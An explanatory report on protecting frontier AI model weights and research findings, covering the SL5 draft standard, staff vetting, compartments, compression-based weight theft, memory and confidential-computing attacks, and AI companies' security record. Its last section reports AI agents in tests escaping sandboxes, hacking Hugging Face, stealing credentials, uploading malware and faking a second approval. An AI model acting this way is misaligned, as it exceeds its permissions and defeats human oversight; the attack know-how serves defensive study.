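No one may be alone in a Red Zone, and the most sensitive operations on weights need approval from two people. At least one must be a "custodian", someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels. A spy who recruited one custodian would still need to recruit or deceive a second person.

The draft lets each laboratory choose which operations need two approvals. Restarts are too frequent for people to approve, so a laboratory could leave them to software. Repairs are harder to exempt. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 80 failures a day, and if a quarter of them needed hands-on repair, pairs of authorised people would have to make 20 visits a day.

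Entry rules could be an even greater burden. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Staff one level below them and suppliers' engineers need a custodian with them at all times. But everyone who uses the protected network has to work in a Red Zone, because that is where its computers are. If a laboratory had 500 researchers who needed escorts and each custodian could watch five of them, it would need 100 custodians on every shift.

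The laboratory could instead make all 500 researchers custodians, but the risk of betrayal grows with the number of custodians. The two-person rule would limit what one traitor could do to the weights, but they could still learn a great deal about the research. The draft's entry rules therefore work best for a small staff, which few leading laboratories have.

### Vetting the staff

Every job in the draft's scheme has one of five sensitivity levels. At the third level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also tell the laboratory about their travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. All employees fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances. The laboratory rescreens ordinary staff every 18 months and custodians every 13 months. It also interviews people who know the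 applicants for the top two levels.

A company can do all of this, but only with records it may lawfully see, which exclude classified files on foreign spies. The paper calls private vetting inherently limited and says that laboratories may need government help to reach SL5. Government vetting may not be enough either, since Klaus Fuchs got into Los Alamos on a government's assurance.

The law also makes private vetting harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that in California, where most leading laboratories have their headquarters, an employer must disclose the nature and scope of any outside investigation it commissions into an employee or applicant. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because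 a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. This would avoid the difficulty, but anyone the government wrongly suspected would struggle to correct the mistake.

Nationality is the most difficult issue. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. A ban on foreign staff would remove many of the people a laboratory most needs, and it would not reliably stop spies. At Los Alamos, a rule against foreign-born staff would have kept out Fuchs and the physicist Enrico Fermi, but not the American-born spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass.

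Broad restrictions on access can be disruptive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

Just Security would instead match the checks to the harm each person could do. Most employees would need little more than a check of their immigration status and whether they appear on official lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their travel, contacts and money abroad. The few who could copy raw weights would face checks closer to those for a government clearance. Chip makers and defence contractors already use similar plans to manage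 foreign employees' access to controlled technology, but this does not prove that the approach stops skilled spies.

### Why findings are harder to guard than weights

If a limit on outbound data made a 4-terabyte model take a year to steal, a page of notes would still get out in about a fortieth of a second. A researcher could also memorise the page and take the information out without sending anything over the network.

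Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard a finding is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where they keep it, and how easily outsiders can work it out from the finished product. Participants in their workshop said that some of the most important findings, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are small enough that they could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

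A thief could have reused some findings in every later model. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model with people's judgements of its answers.

The report's main proposal is to divide findings into compartments, so that few people know everything and a single leak reveals only part of the work. Each level listed below includes the measures from the levels before it. The lowest level has no compartments.

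| Level of protection for findings | How compartments work | Other effects on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training and checks when people leave |
| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the list | No personal devices or removable drives |
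| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files | Remote work only from approved offices, reviews of publications, limits on foreign travel and searches on leaving |
| 5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate staff, suppliers and networks | No remote work, stricter travel limits and possibly living on site |

Barring researchers from having access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once would limit leaks, but it would also prevent some discoveries, because AI research often requires combining knowledge from different areas. In one of the report's scenarios, a team has invented a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and a researcher who prepares training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different data. At level 2, she could get the information by showing that she needed it. At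 level 5, if both compartments were among the most sensitive, she would have to transfer from one to the other after a formal review, perhaps with a waiting period.

Other measures have less obvious drawbacks. At level 4, a laboratory may give different groups slightly altered versions of a secret recipe so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Unless someone keeps track of the changes, researchers might waste weeks trying to explain a result caused by a deliberate error.

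The workshop's experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about soundproof rooms and protection against stray signals. People from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most people from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Of the 20 participants, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is stronger on how spies work than on how much the rules would slow research.

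A laboratory does not have to protect findings as strongly as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide, and take no position on which findings should be secret. Many companies might sensibly choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for findings. That would stop most state attempts to copy a model, but a foreign state with enough chips and engineers could still steal the methods and train its own.

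### What it would cost

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does not estimate what its measures would cost or how much they would slow research. The only relevant published price appears to be Nevo's "tens of billions" of dollars for full-size SL5 data centres. Nevo gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of that would be for security. The hardware for five sites like Colossus would cost $35 billion without any special protection.

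The published timetables are more consistent. Nevo estimates that the effort would take two to three years, and the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029 allows about that long from its publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the buildings for their highest level can take years because they need specialised construction and official approval. These are all planning estimates, and no one has completed such a project for a large AI cluster. If suitable chips arrived late, the rest of the project would presumably be delayed too.

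No published study measures how much SL5 would slow a laboratory. Aschenbrenner's 10% figure was only an example. The SL5 team is building mock data centres, which could provide better figures if companies ran the same research tasks inside and outside them and published the difference.

### Who can supply what

The table sorts the main measures by who would have to provide them. All of them require money, but money alone is enough only for those in the first row.

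| Supplier | Measures | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Any owner with enough money | Shielded buildings, guards, an isolated network, outbound limits, paired commercial encryptors, signed code, two-person rules and compartments | Whether a company that certifies its own building is as secure as one that a government has inspected |
| Chip makers | Accelerators that keep data from their hosts, encrypt their links, reject unsigned code and resist tampering | Whether enough will be ready by 2028 or 2029 |
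| Governments | Vetting that uses classified records, intelligence about attackers, encryptors certified by the NSA for government use, access to government-approved chip factories and changes to employment law | Which companies would get this help, and on what terms |
| Nobody yet | Reliable detection of hostile training data, and secure training of one model across distant sites | Whether research will solve either problem in time |

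A government can lend much of what the third row lists without owning the cluster. Its contractors can already use NSA-certified encryptors and approved chip factories, so a company could get access to both by taking a suitable government contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These could include help with vetting, shared intelligence, joint test attacks and better protection for data centres. The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities for the government.

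A company can refuse this help. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading laboratories as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. The SL5 draft supports part of that view, since it expresses doubt that companies can vet staff well enough alone. It gives less support to the idea that the state must own the cluster, because a rich company can buy most of what the design requires.

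A national laboratory that does classified work would already have cleared staff, suitable buildings and experience of running isolated networks. It would still need accelerators that only a few companies can design, and its orders are too small to influence those companies much. National programmes will therefore probably get accelerators that meet the SL5 requirements only if the largest private buyers also demand them, or if governments use law or subsidies to get chip makers to build them.

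## Experiments on theft and sabotage

Researchers have tested several of the SL5 draft's defences separately, usually on one machine. The limit on outbound data is the easiest to check because doing so mostly requires arithmetic.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A thief who has already reached the weights still has to get them out through whatever connection the owner allows:

time to copy = size of weights ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

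The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, an uncompressed copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to send. That gives a security team more than two weeks to notice the theft, provided the limit covers every way data can leave.

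Companies often compress their models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can compress a model further, then repair the damage by retraining it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retrained it on a billion tokens of text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When a leading method designed for everyday use compressed the same model that far, the model scored no better than random guessing.

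| Compression factor | Evidence that the model still works | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 4 | Companies serve models this way | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 16 | Exam scores of one small model | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | Top of the range that the study considers feasible | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| 160 | Similarity of the restored weights to the originals, for one 70-billion-parameter model | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

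The evidence is weaker for the figures further down the table. Even the factor of 16 is slightly too high, since 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. When the team compressed the small model 28-fold, its score dropped to 48.4%. A seven-billion-parameter model did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, though the team retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. For the 160-fold figure, the team compared the weights of Llama-3-70B before and after compression but did not check whether the model could still answer questions. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, which is bad news for owners of frontier models if it holds up. An owner could reasonably plan for a factor of 16 and treat 100 as possible.

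The thief also needs chips for the retraining, but not many. Retraining on a billion tokens uses about 0.014% as much text as Qwen2's original training. The same share of GPT-4's $78 million training cost would be about $11,000. Even if a large model needed 1%, the cost would be $780,000, less than 0.1% of the budget of a $1 billion operation.

### Why customers make the limit harder to set

If a thief compresses the model 16-fold, the owner has to cut the permitted rate by the same factor, to about 0.6 megabits per second, for the theft to still take 18.5 days. Whether this is practical depends on how many people use the model. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. The reduced rate would then be enough for more than 200,000 users, if their requests are spread evenly through the day. A service with 100 million users would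 need about 280 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would copy the uncompressed model in 16 hours.

A research cluster with a few hundred staff can therefore operate under a much lower limit than a commercial service. This gives a small national programme an advantage, unless it also opens its models to the public or lets scientists take large datasets away.

The time needed to steal a model's weights also depends on the kind of output the service produces. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has broken into a company's servers and hides pieces of a GPT-4-sized model's weights in answers sent to accounts the thief controls. With the study's highest figures for the number of accounts and for how much each answer can hide, the theft takes about 6,000 days if the service produces only text. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts this to 188 days. If the company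 has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. If the service gives every user one image a day, the theft takes 118 days even without compression.

The model's weakest assumption is the fixed daily chance of detection, because a thief who sends more data should be easier to spot. The calculation also leaves out insiders, who might carry the weights out on a drive, where a limit on outbound traffic would not stop them.

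### Three defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to protect them. The first was extra training that makes the weights harder to compress. It enlarged the compressed file by 3–10%, so a 28-hour theft would take at most about three hours longer.

The second defence keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves exactly as before but pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. The researchers found that standard mathematics could convert pieces of the model's attention layers back into a common form. They restored one layer of a small model with little effort, but relearning the whole model at once was much harder. The defence may therefore still slow a thief down somewhat, although nobody should rely on it alone.

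The third defence was a hidden watermark recording when and where a copy of the weights was used. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They recommend this defence most strongly because it works and takes almost no computing time. But it only helps an owner trace a theft that has already happened, and it would have little effect on a foreign state that runs the model in secret. The team did not test it against someone trying to remove it. They also tested it against far less training than the billion tokens needed to repair a compressed model, which is over 800 times as much.

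### Scrambling the memory

Some thieves could bypass the network by reading the weights directly from an accelerator's memory or from the link between the accelerator and its host. They would get raw, unlabelled bytes, but these are usually enough to rebuild the model because the software that runs it stores the weights in long, unbroken blocks in a predictable order.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes software that breaks up this order. CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random sequence, scatters their pieces across the accelerator's memory and fills the link with harmless traffic to slow copying. The program that serves the model keeps a map of where each piece is.

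The team then attacked their own system, assuming that the thief already knew the model's structure and had one correct answer to check each attempt against. In about eight hours, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They also simulated a device that spies on the link and tries to copy a simple yes-or-no classifier. With CloakLM, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

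CloakLM did not measurably slow the model's answers, but loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Re-scattering the pieces takes around 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and an operator can do it as often as the risk seems to justify.

CloakLM, however, assumes a fairly weak attacker. It trusts the host's operating system and drivers, whereas the SL5 draft assumes that an attacker controls the host. An attacker with that control could read the map. The software also protects only finished models, not training runs. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft expensive, not impossible. Eight hours is a short test for a defence against states that can spend years on an attack, and a patient attacker might find a better way to match the pieces than trying one order after another. CloakLM would be a sensible extra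 layer on rented machines, where other customers and the cloud company's hardware are the main worry.

### Cheap devices against confidential computing

Confidential computing depends on encrypted memory and on attestation, a signed record proving that a machine is genuine and its protections are on. In 2025, academic teams defeated it three times by fitting a small circuit board between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

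| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | The key an Intel server uses to prove that it is genuine |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Keys from Intel and AMD servers, and a way to pass Nvidia's attestation with no protection running |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University made WireTap from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the team extracted the key within 45 minutes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the work to current servers in *TEE.fail*. The cost of such equipment had fallen from about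 $170,000, as estimated by earlier researchers, to about $1,000 or less.

The attacks all work because when a server writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted version is identical both times. Someone watching the memory can't read the data directly but can recognise repeats, and with enough of them can work out a secret. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption each time. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this feature in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a workaround and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

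The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel (2025) said WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, although an optional setting on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It maintained this position after the third attack, TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

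AMD reacted differently to a flaw that could be exploited without a physical device. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack in which a dishonest cloud company could use a server's firmware to read a customer's protected memory. AMD does claim to protect customers against that firmware, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for what appears to be the same flaw. In effect, the chip makers take responsibility for attacks through software and leave physical security to whoever owns the building.

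That division suits a guarded cluster better than a rented one. Somebody has to install the device by hand, and TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Installing the device inside a Red Zone, where nobody is allowed to be alone, would be difficult but not impossible. KU Leuven's researchers say maintenance staff could be one route, and a large cluster needs repairs every day.

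A stolen attestation key is more worrying, because the thief doesn't have to take it from the cluster under attack. Someone could buy an ordinary server, extract its key at home, and use the key to make an unprotected machine look protected. If a cluster's software sent weights to any machine with a valid attestation, it might send them to the thief. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the processors known to be in secure places and refusing all others. An owner who bought every machine in the building can easily keep such a list, but a programme that rents capacity would need the cloud company to supply one and keep it accurate.

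Nvidia's version of confidential computing also leaves a gap inside the accelerator. According to Jain and colleagues, it controls who may read the accelerator's memory but does not encrypt the contents. They put the delay it adds to a model's answers at 10–20%. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth among the most important improvements to AI security, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

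### Ruining a model with memory errors

The best-known sabotage experiments use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Each bit is stored as an electric charge, and reading one row of memory many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next row, changing a 1 to a 0 or the reverse. An attacker can therefore alter data they have no permission to change.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They changed only eight bits, but changing one was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. In the 16-bit format they tested, the most damaging bit sets the scale of the number, and changing it can multiply a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655.

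Such a large loss would show up in any routine test, so the attack works better for disruption than for secret sabotage. Other researchers have used flipped bits to plant hidden behaviour in models, but GPUHammer did not test this. The attacker also had to share the card with the victim, and error correction was off.

Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data. On cards like the A6000, it can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. After the experiment, Nvidia urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025). *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud companies renting out cards with error correction off by default, probably because it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. The paper also showed that memory errors can be used to get around the card's access controls. This could let an attacker read or change anything in the card's memory,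 so a technique for sabotage could also be used for theft.

Nvidia's advice worked for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a way to cause 72,000 to 377,000 wrong bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first experiment. Across four types of card, there were 387 places where two bits in the same block went wrong and two places where three did. Error correction can report a double error but not fix it, and it may miss a triple error. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. The paper also showed that an ordinary user could still take control of the machine.

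Nvidia now recommends combining several defences, according to a notice that OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, sent to its members. The company advises owners to keep error correction on, restrict which parts of the host's memory a card can reach, watch for unusual errors and resets, and use data-centre products where security matters most. OSG told its members to check shared machines first.

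### From one machine to a guarded cluster

All four cards in the GPUThor study use graphics memory, whereas the accelerators in the largest AI clusters use high-bandwidth memory. None of these experiments produced errors in high-bandwidth memory on an accelerator. However, tests with special equipment have caused errors in an older version of it after about 20,000 rapid accesses to a row, compared with 10,000 for DDR4. GPUBreach adds that Nvidia's notice covers several generations of chips, including Hopper and Blackwell, which many AI clusters use. An attack on a leading cluster's memory is therefore plausible, but no one has demonstrated it publicly.

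The attacker also has to run their own program on the accelerator. Under the SL5 draft, only signed programs run near the most valuable weights, so an attacker would need an insider, a tampered program or a flaw in the checks. Shared scientific machines are more exposed because users run their own programs on them.

Some laboratory results do not scale to large models. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) altered a small wireless device so that it leaked a model by radio, one byte per message. The largest model they tried leaked within two hours. Leaking a 2-terabyte model at 1,000 messages a second would take 63 years, and a data centre can ban wireless equipment. But the same channel could send a 32-byte encryption key in 32 messages. Experiments that extract small secrets, such as WireTap and TEE.fail, are therefore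 more informative for the owner of a large cluster than experiments that extract small models.

The GPUThor team also tested only one or a few cards of each type. One of the four types accounted for 306 of the 387 double errors, and it is unclear from the data whether that whole type is weak or the team happened to get a bad card. A large owner could test its cards before installing them and reject the worst, but as with checks for tampering, the cost would rise with the number of cards.

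The other defences also give large owners little advantage. CloakLM is about 300 lines of code, and a watermark takes a fraction of a second. If confidential computing slowed every accelerator by 10%, an owner would need 11% more of them to do the same work, whether the cluster had 5,000 or 500,000. Size would help mainly in persuading Intel and AMD to change how their processors encrypt memory.

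Sabotage can do more damage on a larger cluster. If one crashed card makes every chip wait ten minutes, at $2 per chip per hour, each crash wastes about $1,800 on a machine the size of Isambard-AI and $33,000 on one with 100,000 chips. Software like Meta's, which lets the rest of the cluster keep running, reduces the loss. If operators counted failures by card, they would also quickly notice one that crashed every hour, even though a 100,000-chip cluster has about 80 failures a day.

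## The security record of private AI companies

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used computing power equal to about 2.9 million H100 chips, more than twelve times what the Genesis Mission's Solstice will have. Their security has not kept up with their computing power. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and industrial spies but not skilled state hackers.

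The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories could do much more and the government should require it.

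Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can read a company's policies and interview its former staff but cannot easily check whether an approval rule works in practice. But the lack of access could make the rating too high or too low, since an outsider would also miss weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, so the exact rating is fairly weak evidence.

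If the SL3 rating is right, security has probably improved since 2024, when RAND thought that AI companies had not fully carried out even its most urgent measures. But SL3 is still two levels below the level needed to defend against a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Better evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which has little commercial reason to understate its own security. The company sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original idea was to require stricter protection against misuse and theft for models with more dangerous abilities.

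In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 protections on its best models were designed to stop non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It excluded state attackers with new chains of zero-day flaws, because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August report kept this exclusion and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

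Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" covers more people than the name suggests, because it defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can ask for temporary access. An engineer with such access counts as sophisticated even without training in espionage. RAND's SL3, by contrast, should stop an insider with real access. If the two organisations mean roughly the same thing by access, Anthropic's own description places its security slightly below SL3, as the reviewers do. For OpenAI, the case rests mainly on Rosen's judgement and the newspaper's two sources.

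Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights. Some of them resemble measures in the SL5 draft but are much less strict.

| Anthropic's control | Closest measure in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Network limits on how fast data can leave sensitive areas | A device that physically caps the rate at which data leaves each weight enclave |
| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Two people approve, at least one of them a custodian with the highest staff clearance |
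| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Only tested and signed programs run near the weights |
| Separate network areas for different levels of sensitivity | No connection between the protected network and any outside network |

The other controls include physical security keys for logging in and a rule that people with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without saying which six. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of defence the company uses but not how well each one works. Hiding weak points from attackers is sensible, but it makes the objection about outside reviewers harder to settle.

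Anthropic gave three reasons why theft is becoming harder to prevent. One is that the company keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others. If each provider had an independent 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of a breach that reaches the weights, the yearly risk would be about 8% with four providers and 15% with eight. A company that quickly rents computing power from whichever providers have it available may therefore become easier to steal from as it grows.

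Selling the models also means more places need protection. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also had versions for national security work on Amazon's secret and top-secret networks, where every user needs a security clearance and Anthropic did not monitor what users did.

Another reason is that Anthropic expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. The last is that it expects theft of its model weights to become more attractive as it closes easier ways to access the models' abilities.

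A model that a company never sells should be easier to protect. As of August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and criticised the company for still using only ASL-3 protections. With no customers to serve, Anthropic could in principle run the model in an isolated building with a very low limit on outbound data. But Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. Isolation would interrupt much of this work unless the company moved the work into the building too.

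Rosen likewise told the Financial Times that better security across the industry would require companies to isolate systems, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models.

### How outsiders and employees got in

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In April 2023 executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

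OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it judged this without the classified information that the FBI could have checked. Because OpenAI did not report the breach to the government, the government also could not warn other laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His later essay partly continued that argument with the company.

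Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, already had access to the internal files he took. According to prosecutors, he copied text from them into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not a model's weights. A limit of one megabit per second on outgoing data would let 2,000 pages of plain text through in under a minute.

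Both thefts involved knowledge, and what AI companies know now includes discoveries that spy agencies would want for their own sake. In December 2026, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some of the encryption standards protecting banks, communications and national security information, as Mehta reported. A leak from a staff forum could therefore do far more damage today than in 2023.

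People have also gained unauthorised access to AI companies' systems through suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key, a code that lets a program use the company's models. The flaw could be exploited for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights, customer data or access to the company's core networks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

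From May 2025 to April 2026, work by about 50,000 people at Anthropic's suppliers ran by mistake without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic's later review found no worrying misuse. Still, a company that missed this for eleven months could presumably also miss a mistake in the rules that control access to its model weights.

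Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Companies run such programmes to find flaws before criminals do, so the episode counts partly in OpenAI's favour. It is also evidence that a commercially available model can help outsiders get into a leading AI company's product. Nobody has publicly reported that the model weights were at risk, and the public part of a chatbot can have flaws that give no access to them.

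### Weights that did leak

The best-known leaks of model weights began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on an anonymous message board. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, put a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark.

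Neither case tested a company's defences against hackers, but both companies lost control of the weights once outsiders held copies. Installing a company's model at a national laboratory carries the same risk, because the laboratory is also an outsider with a copy.

By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of a leading company's best model, and the known incidents of 2026 do not include such a theft. This is weaker evidence against theft by a state than by a criminal gang, because a gang would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, whereas a state would want to keep the theft secret.

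The lack of reported thefts is weaker evidence against theft by states than by gangs, because a state theft is less likely to become public. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. If you had thought it 50% likely that a gang had stolen a leading model, and that such a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of no theft should lower your estimate to 17%. If a state theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the same lack of reports would lower a 50% estimate to just 47%.

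The public record therefore fits the SL3 rating quite well. It suggests that leading companies can keep ordinary criminals away from their best weights, but it contains very little evidence about whether they can keep states away. The company insiders who told Harris and Harris that state hackers were regularly stealing weights could be right, since nothing in the record contradicts them.

### AI agents inside the defences

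Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began during AI companies' tests of their own models. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment by finding a zero-day flaw, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform many developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) argued that every company should rethink how it secures AI agents.

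No public account shows that OpenAI's weights left the company in this episode. The danger to weights comes from the agent having crossed a barrier from the inside. A cluster's owner might build strong defences against outside hackers and then run an agent behind them that is as good as the hackers at finding flaws.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because an outside evaluator had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. To measure the models' abilities, Anthropic had also turned off their safeguards against hacking. The models stole login details and uploaded malware to legitimate collections of code.

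According to thezvi, models had this unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic found the three intrusions only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Intrusions occurred in about one run in 47,000, which is rare, but a company that runs agents all day should still expect some.

Public bodies face the same difficulty when they test these models. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, with internet access, and the models acted against real targets in ten runs. In the worst case, according to ai.rud.is, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it. Inside a company, an agent that did this could defeat a rule requiring two people to approve a change if the rule only checked for two accounts.

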